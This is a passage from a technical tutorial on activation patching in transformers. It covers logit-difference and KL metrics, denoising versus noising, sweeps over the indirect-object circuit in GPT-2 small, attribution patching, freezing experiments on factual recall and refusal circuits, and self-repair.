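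Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the names task, GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, which lower the right name's logit. Under replacement, "Mary" has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. One of these heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold. Logit difference detected both heads because it has no lower limit.

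Logit difference can also make a damaging patch look like a partial recovery. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit, the logit difference is 0. In the worked example, the recovery is then (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, even though the patch has restored nothing about the clean prompt. A recovery of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The simplest check is to look at the probability of the right answer, or its logarithm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the damaged model would give "Paris" a probability of only 0.00002.

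KL divergence is more useful when the behaviour isn't a choice between two answers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses it to study the wording of a model's written reasoning, where no single token is the right one. Patching two selected groups of tokens recovered 16.2% of the divergence in one model and 19.3% in another. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, and across the experiments recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that from patching the same number of random tokens. KL divergence also penalises any departure from the clean run, so overshooting can't improve a patch's score. However, it counts changes unrelated to the question.

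Accuracy is easy to understand but too coarse for an initial search. In the simplified model, a patched logit difference of +0.5 counts as a success and −0.1 as a failure, although the two results are close. If ten sublayers each contribute a tenth of the answer, patching them one at a time may cross the threshold for only one sublayer, or for none, and accuracy would then miss the contributions of the rest. Accuracy is better suited to testing a finished explanation, or to tasks that need a whole generated response. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, for instance, counts how many of 215 changed outcomes each patch restores.

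Recovery is a ratio, so one pair with a small gap can dominate the mean. If the gap is only 0.1, a change of 0.3 gives a recovery of 3. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limits the influence of such pairs by pulling values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles back to those percentiles. Researchers can also exclude pairs whose gap is below a minimum set before the experiment, or divide the average change by the average gap, which gives pairs with small gaps little weight. Recovery can also exceed 1 when the gap isn't small, because a patch may push the answer beyond its clean value.

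### Denoising and noising

Denoising tests whether a clean value is enough to restore the behaviour in the corrupted run. Noising tests whether the clean run can keep the behaviour without that value. Its score is the fraction of the gap that the patch removes:

loss = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

These tests can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) has two attention layers. Let the numbers a₁ and a₂ measure the signal each layer sends. Both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

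If either layer suffices, the output is min(1, a₁ + a₂). The clean run gives 1 and the corrupted run gives 0. Denoising the first layer sets a₁ to 1 and leaves a₂ at 0, so the output rises to 1, a recovery of 100%. Noising the first layer sets a₁ to 0 and leaves a₂ at 1, so the output stays at 1. Someone who noised only one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer mattered, although noising both would reduce the output to 0.

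If both layers are needed, the output is max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1). The clean and corrupted runs again give 1 and 0. Denoising one layer now leaves the output at 0, while noising one layer reduces it from 1 to 0. In a third circuit, the two signals add up, and patching one layer gives the same result in both directions.

| Circuit | Output | Recovery from denoising one layer | Loss from noising one layer |
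| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either layer suffices | min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 100% | 0% |
| Both layers are needed | max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 0% | 100% |
| Each contributes half | (a₁ + a₂) / 2 | 50% | 50% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these OR, AND and ADDER gates and looked for them in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections between components using both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, whereas removing two ADDER connections did considerably more damage than removing one.

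The OR result follows partly from the definition, because the OR label goes to connections that noising missed. The AND and ADDER patterns follow less directly from the labels, so they are better evidence that the gates describe something real. Chen and colleagues also found that OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections typically joined components with different functions. The labels depend on the noising and denoising searches being equally thorough. If noising returns a much longer list of connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

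### When layers depend on each other

In the toy circuits, neither layer reads the other's output. In a real model, later layers read earlier outputs, which affects both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer's MLP combines the two words to predict "Prize". The corrupted prompt contains random words.

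Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its saved value was computed from both words. Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising either one breaks the answer. So even if denoising an MLP output gives full recovery, earlier attention may have been essential for producing that output. Denoising finds a point where the complete signal is available, while noising is better at finding the chain of steps that leads there.

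Backup components complicate noising. In the names task, disabling a name mover causes other heads to compensate for part of its effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this replaced about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is often still visible, but the component looks much less important than it is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one way to find the backups: remove the main components first, then search again. Denoising alone may not find them, because a head that is idle in the clean run has little in its saved output to restore.

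The direction can also become meaningless when the two prompts are interchangeable. Copying a value from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run is noising if "Paris" counts as the right answer, and denoising if "Rome" does. Both descriptions refer to the same patched run, and if the score is logit difference, the loss under the first equals the recovery under the second. If a study uses each prompt as the clean one in turn and averages the results, as Zhang and Nanda did with their factual pairs, denoising and noising must give the same average, and all three circuits in the table would score 50%.

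To tell the circuits apart, the researcher needs a corrupted prompt that doesn't use the mechanism. For the names task, this could be a sentence with three different names, so that there is no repeated name to detect. Denoising then tests what is enough to start the mechanism, and noising tests what it needs to keep working.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating a successful patch as proof that the patched components are *the* mechanism, since other components might also have been sufficient. It endorses testing both patching directions as a practical step towards addressing this problem. Testing both doubles the number of patched runs, but adding another score takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the logits.

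### Which choice suits which question

| Question | Prompts | Patch | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the model have enough information to choose this answer? | Aligned, with one detail changed | Denoise one output at a time | Logit difference, checked against the right answer's probability |
| Which outputs does the behaviour depend on? | A corrupted prompt that doesn't use the mechanism | Noise one output at a time | Logit difference |
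| Do several outputs back each other up? | The same | Denoise each alone, then noise them singly and together | Logit difference |
| What changes the wording or the whole distribution? | One detail changed, aligned if possible | Either direction, with random patches for comparison | KL divergence |
| Does a proposed set of components account for the behaviour? | A wide range of prompts | Noise everything outside the set | Accuracy and logit difference |

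## Running the sweep over layers and positions

One patch tests one vector at one position. To find where a behaviour arises, a researcher repeats the patch at every block and every token position and arranges the recoveries in a grid, with a row for each block and a column for each token. Doing this for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs gives three grids, which researchers usually plot as heat maps.

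### The algorithm and its cost

The sweep needs one clean run, one unpatched corrupted run and then one patched run for every cell. In outline:

```
clean_logits, saved = run_and_save(clean_prompts)
high = score(clean_logits)
low  = score(run(corrupted_prompts))

for site in [resid_pre, attn_out, mlp_out]:
    for layer in all_layers:
        for pos in all_positions:
            logits = run(corrupted_prompts,
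                         patch=(site, layer, pos, saved))
            recovery[site, layer, pos] = (score(logits) - low) / (high - low)
```

Each patched run starts from the corrupted prompt, so patches don't accumulate. A cell in the layer-by-position grid gives the effect of one replacement, with all earlier activations left corrupted.

TransformerLens' `get_act_patch_block_every` function runs the loops for all three sites and returns one array of size 3 × layers × positions. The library's reference page, *transformer_lens.patching*, also describes functions that compute a single map, such as `get_act_patch_attn_out`. All of these functions record the number that the user's scoring function returns. To get recoveries instead of raw logit differences, the user has to put the recovery formula inside the scoring function.

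GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so a sweep over a 15-token prompt with three sites per block takes 12 × 15 × 3 = 540 patched runs. This is quick on a small model, especially as one run can process a batch of prompts. The number of runs grows with depth and prompt length. Sweeping both sublayer outputs in a model with 80 blocks and a 1,000-token prompt would take 160,000 runs for each matched pair.

Many of those runs are unnecessary. If the two prompts first differ at the eleventh token, the first ten positions hold the same values in both runs, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Patching those ten changes nothing, so the 15-token example needs only the last five columns, or 180 runs instead of 540. The library's general function, `generic_activation_patch`, accepts an explicit list of cells to patch.

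A researcher can also first replace a sublayer's output at all positions at once, then test single positions only in the layers that had an effect. For the 80-block model, the first pass takes 160 runs. It can miss a layer whose effects at two positions cancel.

### Cells with a fixed value

The architecture fixes some cells in advance, whatever the model has learned. In a matched pair that differs in one token:

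- every cell before the changed token is 0 in all three maps
- the residual stream at the changed token, at the start of the first block, has a recovery of 1
- attention and MLP outputs in the last block are 0 everywhere except at the final position, because no later attention sublayer can read the other positions.

These cells test the code without extra runs. They also limit what counts as a finding, because the distinguishing information must start at the changed token and end at the final one in any model that can do the task. The sweep can still show at which layers the information moves, how abruptly it moves, and whether it stops at other tokens on the way.

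### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The names task from the previous section is the usual worked example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for it, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the model gets some prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, and a test that required the right name to beat every other token would be harder.

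TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook runs the full sweep while trying to recover the main parts of this circuit with simple tools. One of its clean prompts is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the answer. The notebook has four such pairs and uses each prompt once as the clean one, so it averages over eight prompts. Each prompt is 15 tokens long, including a marker at the start.

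The mean logit difference is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted runs. The two are opposites because both sets contain the same eight prompts with the answers swapped. Using each prompt as both clean and corrupted also cancels the model's bias toward particular names. The clean logit difference is 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid", but the gap between clean and corrupted runs is 7.0 in both cases.

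When the clean and corrupted runs have logit differences of equal size and opposite sign, a patch that damages the model and reduces the logit difference to zero scores 0.5. A cell is therefore good evidence on its own only if it scores well above 0.5.

The notebook numbers the blocks from 0 to 11 and finds the following pattern.

| Map | At the second name | At the final token, "to" |
| --- | --- | --- |
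| Residual stream | Near-complete recovery in the early blocks | Near-complete recovery in the late blocks |
| Attention output | Several early blocks matter | Blocks 7, 8 and 9 raise the score; 10 and 11 don't |
| MLP output | Block 0 matters a lot, the others little | Little effect |

#### The residual map

Up to block 7, all the information about which name is repeated is at the second name. During blocks 7 and 8, it moves to the token "to". The words between them, "gave the bag", don't hold an important share of it at any depth. The map shows the residual stream at the start of each block, so block 7's output first appears in the row for block 8.

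This map doesn't show what the model computes at either position. In *Attribution Patching*, an essay on a faster version of the method, Nanda describes two mechanisms that would produce the same map. The model could detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, then send that result to the token "to". Or it could copy the name "John" to that token and compare it with the earlier names there. In both cases, the information that distinguishes the prompts moves from the second name to "to" during blocks 7 and 8.

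#### The attention map

The attention map shows which sublayers move the information between positions. At "to", the outputs of blocks 7 and 8 have a clear effect, and these blocks contain all four of the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found. From "to", those heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second name. At the second name, the important attention outputs come from earlier blocks. According to the notebook, they come mainly from heads in blocks 3, 5 and 6 that respond to repeated tokens.

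The output of block 9 at "to" also raises the score. This block contains two of the three name movers. Block 10 contains the third, along with one of the two negative name movers. An attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a sweep over whole outputs can show little effect at a block where two heads have strong but opposite effects. If a block with a near-zero cell in the attention map lies between blocks that matter, that is a reason to patch its heads individually.

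Blocks 7 and 9 both score well at "to", but for different reasons. TransformerLens separates them by patching either a head's attention pattern, which determines where it attends, or its value vectors, which determine what it copies from there. For the heads in blocks 7 and 8, only the values matter, because these heads attend to the second name in both runs but copy something different from it. For the name movers, only the pattern matters, because they attend to a different name in each run. Patching whole attention outputs can't distinguish these two cases.

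To find out what the S-inhibition heads copy, Wang and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from sentences that changed either the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. The following table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Information in the patched heads | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Original name and position | 3.55 |
| Random name, original position | 2.45 |
| Original name, reversed position | −0.99 |
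| Reversed name and position | −3.16 |

The name's position matters more than its identity. The heads mostly transmit something like "avoid the name at that place", which fits poorly with the idea that they only copy the name "John" to the end. The notebook's sweep could not have shown this, because changing the second name changes both the position and the identity. Swapping the two names in the opening clause and leaving the second "John" alone would change only the position.

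#### The MLP map

Outside block 0, patching any single MLP output has little effect at any position. The notebook's explanation is that the task mainly requires moving information between tokens, which MLPs can't do.

In their early experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with averages taken over similar sentences containing three different names. Replacing any one MLP after the first left the model largely able to do the task, but replacing all of them together made it unable to. The single-layer results therefore don't show that the model can do the task without its MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work, so their circuit of 26 attention heads describes what attention contributes while the MLPs continue to run.

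### Why the first MLP scores highly

The output of MLP 0 has a large effect at the second name, as is common in GPT-2 small whatever the task. Removing this MLP altogether ruins the model's performance. A tentative explanation from TransformerLens is that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the embedding, so later sublayers mostly get the identity of the token at a position from the output of MLP 0 instead of the original embedding.

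GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, which may be the reason. Suppose there were no blocks at all. Ignoring position and normalisation, the logit for token t after token s would be the dot product of their two embeddings:

logit(t after s) = e_s · e_t

If a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the direct path from embedding to logits is symmetric, so "York" after "New" would get the same logit as "New" after "York". The model therefore needs an early step that turns each token's embedding into a representation later blocks can use without this symmetry, and the first MLP is early enough that it could do this. The notebook describes its evidence for this explanation as only suggestive. Wang and colleagues' procedure is compatible with the explanation. To test whether name movers copy names, they took each name's representation from the stream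 after the first MLP and passed it through a name mover's weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time.

If the explanation is right, patching MLP 0 at the changed token is nearly the same as changing the token back. A high score there shows that the prompts differ at that token, which the researcher already knew. The score would be just as high for a pair of prompts about landmarks or sports, so it is not evidence that identifying indirect objects depends on MLPs.

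It is simplest to report MLP 0 separately and leave it out of any average over MLPs. Excluding it when setting the heat map's colour scale also helps, because one very strong cell can make moderate effects elsewhere invisible. To check the explanation, a researcher can save MLP 0's output for "John" from an unrelated sentence, with the name at the same position, and patch that into the corrupted run. If the recovery is about as high as before, the output carries the token's identity and little that is specific to the task.

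A high score for MLP 0 deserves a closer look when it occurs at a token that is the same in both prompts. Token identity can't explain the score there, so the difference between the prompts must have arrived through the first attention sublayer. Another model's first MLP may not behave this way, particularly if the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Attribution patching

An exact sweep reruns the model for every cell. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed during a project at Anthropic, estimates all the cells from a few runs. It treats the score as a straight-line function of each activation near its corrupted value:

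estimated change in score = (clean value − corrupted value) · gradient

Each entry of the gradient vector measures how fast the score would change if the corresponding number in the corrupted run's activation changed slightly. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose an MLP output had only two numbers, (1, 3) in the corrupted run and (3, 2) in the clean run, with a gradient of (0.4, −0.2). The estimate is 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.0. If the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is 8, the estimated recovery is 0.125. For noising, the researcher swaps the clean and corrupted values and takes the gradient in the clean run.

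The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. This gives estimates for every block, position and site at once. Exact patching of single heads in GPT-2 XL, on a prompt of 100 tokens, would need 120,000 forward passes, one for each of 1,200 heads at each position. Nanda calculates that the method is about 30,000 times faster in this case.

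The `save` hook described earlier detaches the vector from PyTorch's record of the computation, so it can't collect gradients. The corrupted run needs a hook that keeps the vector attached. The TransformerLens notebook also switches gradients off at the start to save memory, so they have to be switched back on for this run.

The estimate for an attention output equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for all positions equals the sum of the estimates for each position. Estimates for sublayers in different blocks don't add up this way, because changing an earlier sublayer changes what a later one computes.

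#### How well it approximates an exact patch

Nanda compared estimated and exact patching effects on the names task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP (MLP 0), but good for attention outputs, individual heads and all other MLP outputs.

The estimate is linear, so it works best for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large one. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it divides out the length of the vector, so stretching the stream has no effect on the next sublayer's input. The gradient is therefore zero along the stream's own direction, and the estimate ignores that part of the patch. This causes little error for one sublayer's output, which usually points mostly in other directions, but a serious error for the full stream. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect near the last block, where little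 computation remains, and attributes their failure there to normalisation. A possible remedy is to hold the scaling factor fixed when computing the gradient.

MLP 0 represents a discrete set of tokens. The model's behaviour need not be sensible at points between "John" and "Mary", so the slope at one name poorly predicts its behaviour at the other.

The exact and estimated maps can also disagree about backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, other heads compensated and the logit difference fell by only 5%. An exact patch includes this compensation, but a linear estimate may miss it and rate a head as important even though the model would perform almost as well without it. This error can be useful when the aim is to find every component involved.

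#### The two failures that AtP\* corrects

A tiny estimate for a component with a large effect is a more serious error than an overestimate. An exact patch will expose an overestimate, but researchers may not think to test a component that appears unimportant. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common causes of these underestimates and proposed a corrected method, AtP\*.

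When a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all of it on one token, small changes in the attention scores barely alter the weight on that token, so the slope is close to zero. A large change can still shift nearly all the attention to another token. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens and the weight on one of them is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their attention scores. At z = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch moves z to −2, a linear estimate from that slope gives a drop of 0.02, but the weight actually drops by 0.88, more than 40 times as much.

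When a patch changes a head's query or key, the vectors that determine its attention weights, AtP\* recomputes those weights exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The correction applies only to patches of queries and keys. Patching a whole attention or MLP output may also change where a later head attends, and the estimate of that effect still relies on the slope. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in this way, yet Nanda's estimates for the attention outputs were good, probably because the name movers weren't saturated. Wang and colleagues measured their average attention to the right name at 0.59.

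A sublayer's output can raise the score directly and also lower it by changing what later sublayers do, so the two effects partly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through later sublayers is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the second effect, giving −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value.

To avoid missing components whose effects cancel out, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the mediated effect disrupts the cancellation, so the component no longer appears negligible. This takes up to 12 extra backward passes for GPT-2 small. The benefit shrinks when a study averages over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another.

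Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and the corrections generally improved it. But they tested single neurons and parts of attention heads, and many of the tests used a single prompt pair. The evidence that the approximation works for whole sublayer outputs comes mainly from Nanda's comparison, on one task in one small model.

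#### When to run exact patches

There is rarely a reason to approximate when patching whole sublayers on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that exact patching is already practical in this setting and that their approximate method offers no benefit. The names task needs at most 540 runs, and an exact map doesn't depend on whether the slopes are reliable.

The approximation becomes useful with long prompts, large models, hundreds of matched pairs, or a search that extends to heads and neurons. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to patch individually. Even then, the researcher uses the estimates only to rank the components by absolute size, then patches the top ones exactly and reports only the exact values. For residual-stream patches and MLP 0, the researcher should skip the estimates and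 patch exactly, because the approximation is known to fail there.

If only the top candidates are patched exactly, an important component further down the ranking can be missed. Kramár and colleagues check for such components by patching random subsets of the remaining ones and comparing the results with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect that could have been missed, provided that effects roughly add up when several components are patched together. In a sweep over sublayers, a simpler check is to patch every cell exactly for a few of the matched pairs and see whether any cell with a large effect has a small estimate.

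## Separating direct effects from effects through later sublayers

Patching one sublayer's output changes the input of every later sublayer that reads it, so the recoveries from different sublayers can overlap. A toy model with one block and a residual stream of a single number shows how. The stream starts at x = 0 in both runs. The attention output a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The MLP computes m = max(0, x + a − 1), and the answer score is x + a + m.

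| Run | a | m | Score | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Patch a | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Patch m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Patch a, hold m at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 67% |

The recoveries for a and m add up to 133% because the MLP's one-point contribution to the clean score is counted twice, once for the MLP and once for the attention output that triggered it. The last row removes this overlap by holding m at its corrupted value while patching a. Attention's direct effect is 67%, and the other 33% is its mediated effect through the MLP.

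Both figures for attention are correct. The 100% measures the effect of changing the attention output and letting the rest of the model respond as usual, while the 67% measures only what the attention output adds directly to the score. Comparing attention's 100% with the MLP's 33% would suggest that attention adds three times as much as the MLP, when it adds only twice as much.

In a parallel block, the MLP would read only x, so m would be 0 in both runs and the whole effect of a would be direct. MLPs in later blocks could still respond to the patch, so a parallel design removes only part of the overlap.

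### Freezing

Freezing means holding a later sublayer's output at its unpatched value so that it can't respond to the patch. For a denoising patch, the researcher saves the outputs of the corrupted run as well as those of the clean run. The patched run then processes the corrupted prompt with the clean value at the chosen site and the saved corrupted value at every frozen site. In outline:

```
patch  = {site: clean[site]}
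frozen = {s: corrupted[s] for s in later_sublayers(site)}

total    = score(run(corrupted_prompt, write=patch)) - low
direct   = score(run(corrupted_prompt, write={**patch, **frozen})) - low
mediated = total - direct
```

Here `low` is the score of the unpatched corrupted run. If the patch replaces an attention output in a sequential block, the later sublayers include that block's own MLP.

The full split is useful only at the final position. A patch at "Tower" can reach the answer only through a later attention sublayer, so freezing every later sublayer at every position makes its direct effect exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. For earlier positions, it makes more sense to freeze only some of the later sublayers, such as the MLPs at the patched token. The drop in the patch's effect then shows how much of that effect depended on changes in those MLPs' outputs.

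Partial freezing may cause the sublayers left free to respond in unusual ways. Their input combines the clean patch, the frozen corrupted outputs and the outputs of earlier free sublayers, and neither prompt would have produced this combination.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates direct effects without patching anything. It uses the fact that each output at the final position adds its own share to the logit difference:

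contribution of output c = (c · u) / σ

The vector u is the unembedding vector for the right answer minus the one for the wrong answer, including any fixed weights in the final normalisation, and σ is the factor by which that normalisation divides the stream. If c = (3, 1), u = (0.5, −0.2) and σ = 2, the contribution c·u/σ is (1.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.65. The contributions add up only if σ keeps the value it had in the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) computes them this way.

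With σ held fixed, the effect of a frozen patch equals the output's attribution in the clean run minus its attribution in the corrupted run. If an MLP adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" on every prompt, its attribution is 2 in both runs, so a frozen patch of its output doesn't change the logit difference.

The method takes very little compute because one run gives the attribution of every sublayer. But it leaves out effects that pass through later sublayers. In the names task, the S-inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so attribution would understate their importance.

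Direct attribution can be misleading about a whole family of components. For example, in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small two-block transformers to sort elliptic curves into two classes. By direct attribution, the second block's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much as the first block's MLP and 7.5 times as much as a single attention head. All the attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

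These models read their answer from a special token that has the same embedding for every curve, so all information about the curve must reach that position through attention. Attention's small share means that it wrote little of the answer directly, even though the models could not classify anything without it.

### Freezing one family during factual recall

Meng and colleagues found that MLP outputs mattered more than attention outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. They then tested whether a clean state at that token needs the later MLPs to affect the answer. Starting from the run with a noisy subject, they restored the clean residual stream at that token in one layer. They repeated this with every MLP at the token frozen at its corrupted value, and averaged the results over 1,000 facts.

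With the MLPs frozen, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention at the same token did not produce this difference between layers. These results suggest that an early state identifies the subject but can't supply the fact until MLPs in the middle layers process that state, and that a state from a higher layer already contains the result.

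Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the gap between the frozen and unfrozen results has to close by the end of the last block. Restoring a state at layer 5 leaves more than 40 later MLPs to freeze, while restoring it after the last block leaves none. The evidence is how early the gap closes and how the MLP results differ from the attention results, which are subject to the same constraint.

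The contrast applies only to attention at the subject's own token. Later tokens could still attend to the subject, which is how the fact has to reach the end of the prompt. The average also hides prompts where another token matters more. For a question about the company Mitsubishi Electric, the important state was at "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had little effect.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J, using 501 facts the model predicts correctly. Freezing attention left the curve of effects by layer unchanged. Freezing the MLPs opened a large gap between the new curve and the original, which shrank after layer 8. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel within each block, so the MLPs' role here doesn't depend on an MLP receiving its own block's attention output.

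Ordinary patching in GPT-J also showed a strong effect from attention outputs in the earliest layers at the subject's last token. The paper suggests that attention there assembles the pieces of the name, and takes the freezing result as evidence that attention isn't an important mediator of recall. But a state restored at layer 3 already includes everything earlier attention wrote, so freezing attention after that point tests only whether the effect requires later attention outputs to change. Early attention could still be essential for recognising the name, with MLPs essential for what follows.

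Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) call this procedure severed causal tracing in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. Freezing later sublayers can divide a patch's effect into direct and indirect parts only if the patch has more than a negligible total effect. Their study of commonsense judgments, such as whether soil absorbs oil, illustrates this. Without further training, GPT-2 models performed poorly on these judgments, and restoring clean states revealed no pattern. Clear patterns appeared only after training on the task.

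### Which later sublayers respond in refusal

A freezing experiment can also compare the two families at the same depth. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, did this for refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a harmful request. Their readout extends the logit difference from two tokens to two groups of tokens:

readout = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

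One study measured a readout just before the first token of the answer. To see what each sublayer contributes, the researchers computed the readout from the residual stream before and after adding that sublayer's output. In all 18 instruction-tuned models they tested, MLP outputs raised the readout for harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, more than attention outputs did. However, simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more accurately when they used attention outputs than when they used MLP outputs.

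This suggests that attention supplies information about harmfulness and MLPs turn it into a refusal. But the two measurements don't show that the MLPs respond to what attention supplies. To test this, the researchers swapped attention outputs within matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts at a selected group of layers. In some runs, they also froze selected later MLP outputs at their values from the receiving prompt's unpatched run.

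If S is the readout in each condition, the effect splits as follows:

T = S(swapped) − S(unpatched), the total effect of the swap

B = S(swapped) − S(swapped and restored), the part that restoration blocks

R = S(swapped and restored) − S(unpatched), the part that remains

T = B + R

If the readout is 1 without a patch, 5 after the swap and 2 after restoration, then the total effect T is 5 − 1 = 4, the blocked part B is 5 − 2 = 3 and the remainder R is 2 − 1 = 1. Restoration therefore blocks 75% of the effect. The equation T = B + R holds by algebra for any model, so only the size of B is evidence. R includes effects through all the sublayers that the researchers didn't restore, so it isn't the direct effect of attention.

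#### Restoring MLPs or attention

The main experiment covered seven combinations of model and reasoning mode, with 100 matched pairs and swaps in both directions. B was distinguishable from zero in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, a swap in Llama-3.1-8B, the total effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

B could be large simply because freezing any later sublayers disrupts the effect. Weng and colleagues tested this in three models by restoring either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the same later layers. They chose the layers using 50 pairs and measured the effects on 50 others, so chance patterns in the test pairs could not influence the choice. Restoring MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma4-12B. Restoring attention outputs removed between −34.6% and 19.2%, where a negative figure means the effect grew. Restoring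 MLP outputs removed more of the effect than restoring attention outputs in every model and in both directions.

A negative figure means that restoration increased the swap's effect. This could happen if the later attention sublayers had been counteracting the swap, because freezing them would prevent that.

The comparison is good evidence that later MLPs carry more of the effect than later attention in these three models. The figure for Llama is low partly because this test restored only two of its MLPs. The main experiment restored five and, in the direction that showed an effect, blocked 64% of it.

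#### The choice of layers

The evidence for particular MLP layers is weaker. As a control, the researchers restored one random set of later MLPs in each model, equal in number to the selected set. The table shows the share of the effect that each set blocked, with two values where both swap directions had a measurable effect.

| Model | Selected MLPs | Random later MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% |
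| Qwen3-8B | 65%, 69% | 30%, 30% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82%, 87% | 74%, 84% |

The selected set did better than the random set every time, but only slightly better in Gemma4-12B. The control used only one random draw per model and allowed the two sets to overlap, so it can't show how unusual the selected layers are. Qwen3-8B is the only model where the experiment gives clear evidence for some later MLPs over others.

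A separate experiment swapped attention outputs one layer at a time. This changed the final readout, but the MLP in the same block responded relatively little. The response in these models seems to be spread across MLPs in several later blocks, unlike in the toy model, where the block's own MLP produced the whole mediated effect. Freezing a single MLP would therefore miss most of the response.

The pathway is also much weaker in some models. In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, restoring the selected MLPs blocked only 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other. Most of the rest must have reached the readout directly or through sublayers outside the restored set. Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in most of its blocks, which may or may not be the reason.

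### Self-repair

Later sublayers can also respond to a patch by partly canceling its effect. Researchers call this self-repair when it makes up for the loss of a component. In the names task, for example, backup heads do this when noising disables a name mover.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair among whole sublayers by comparing two measures of importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. For every attention and MLP output at the final position, they computed the direct attribution to the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced the output with values from 15 other factual prompts and recorded how far that logit fell. They expected it to fall by at least the direct attribution, since the replacement removes the output's own contribution and may also disrupt later steps. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. Outside the late layers, the two measures were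 only weakly correlated.

The researchers saw two kinds of compensation on individual prompts. When they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed much more, while other attention outputs barely changed. Several late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The researchers describe these examples as largely anecdotal. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so the compensation did not come from training with parts disabled.

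#### Measuring it

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

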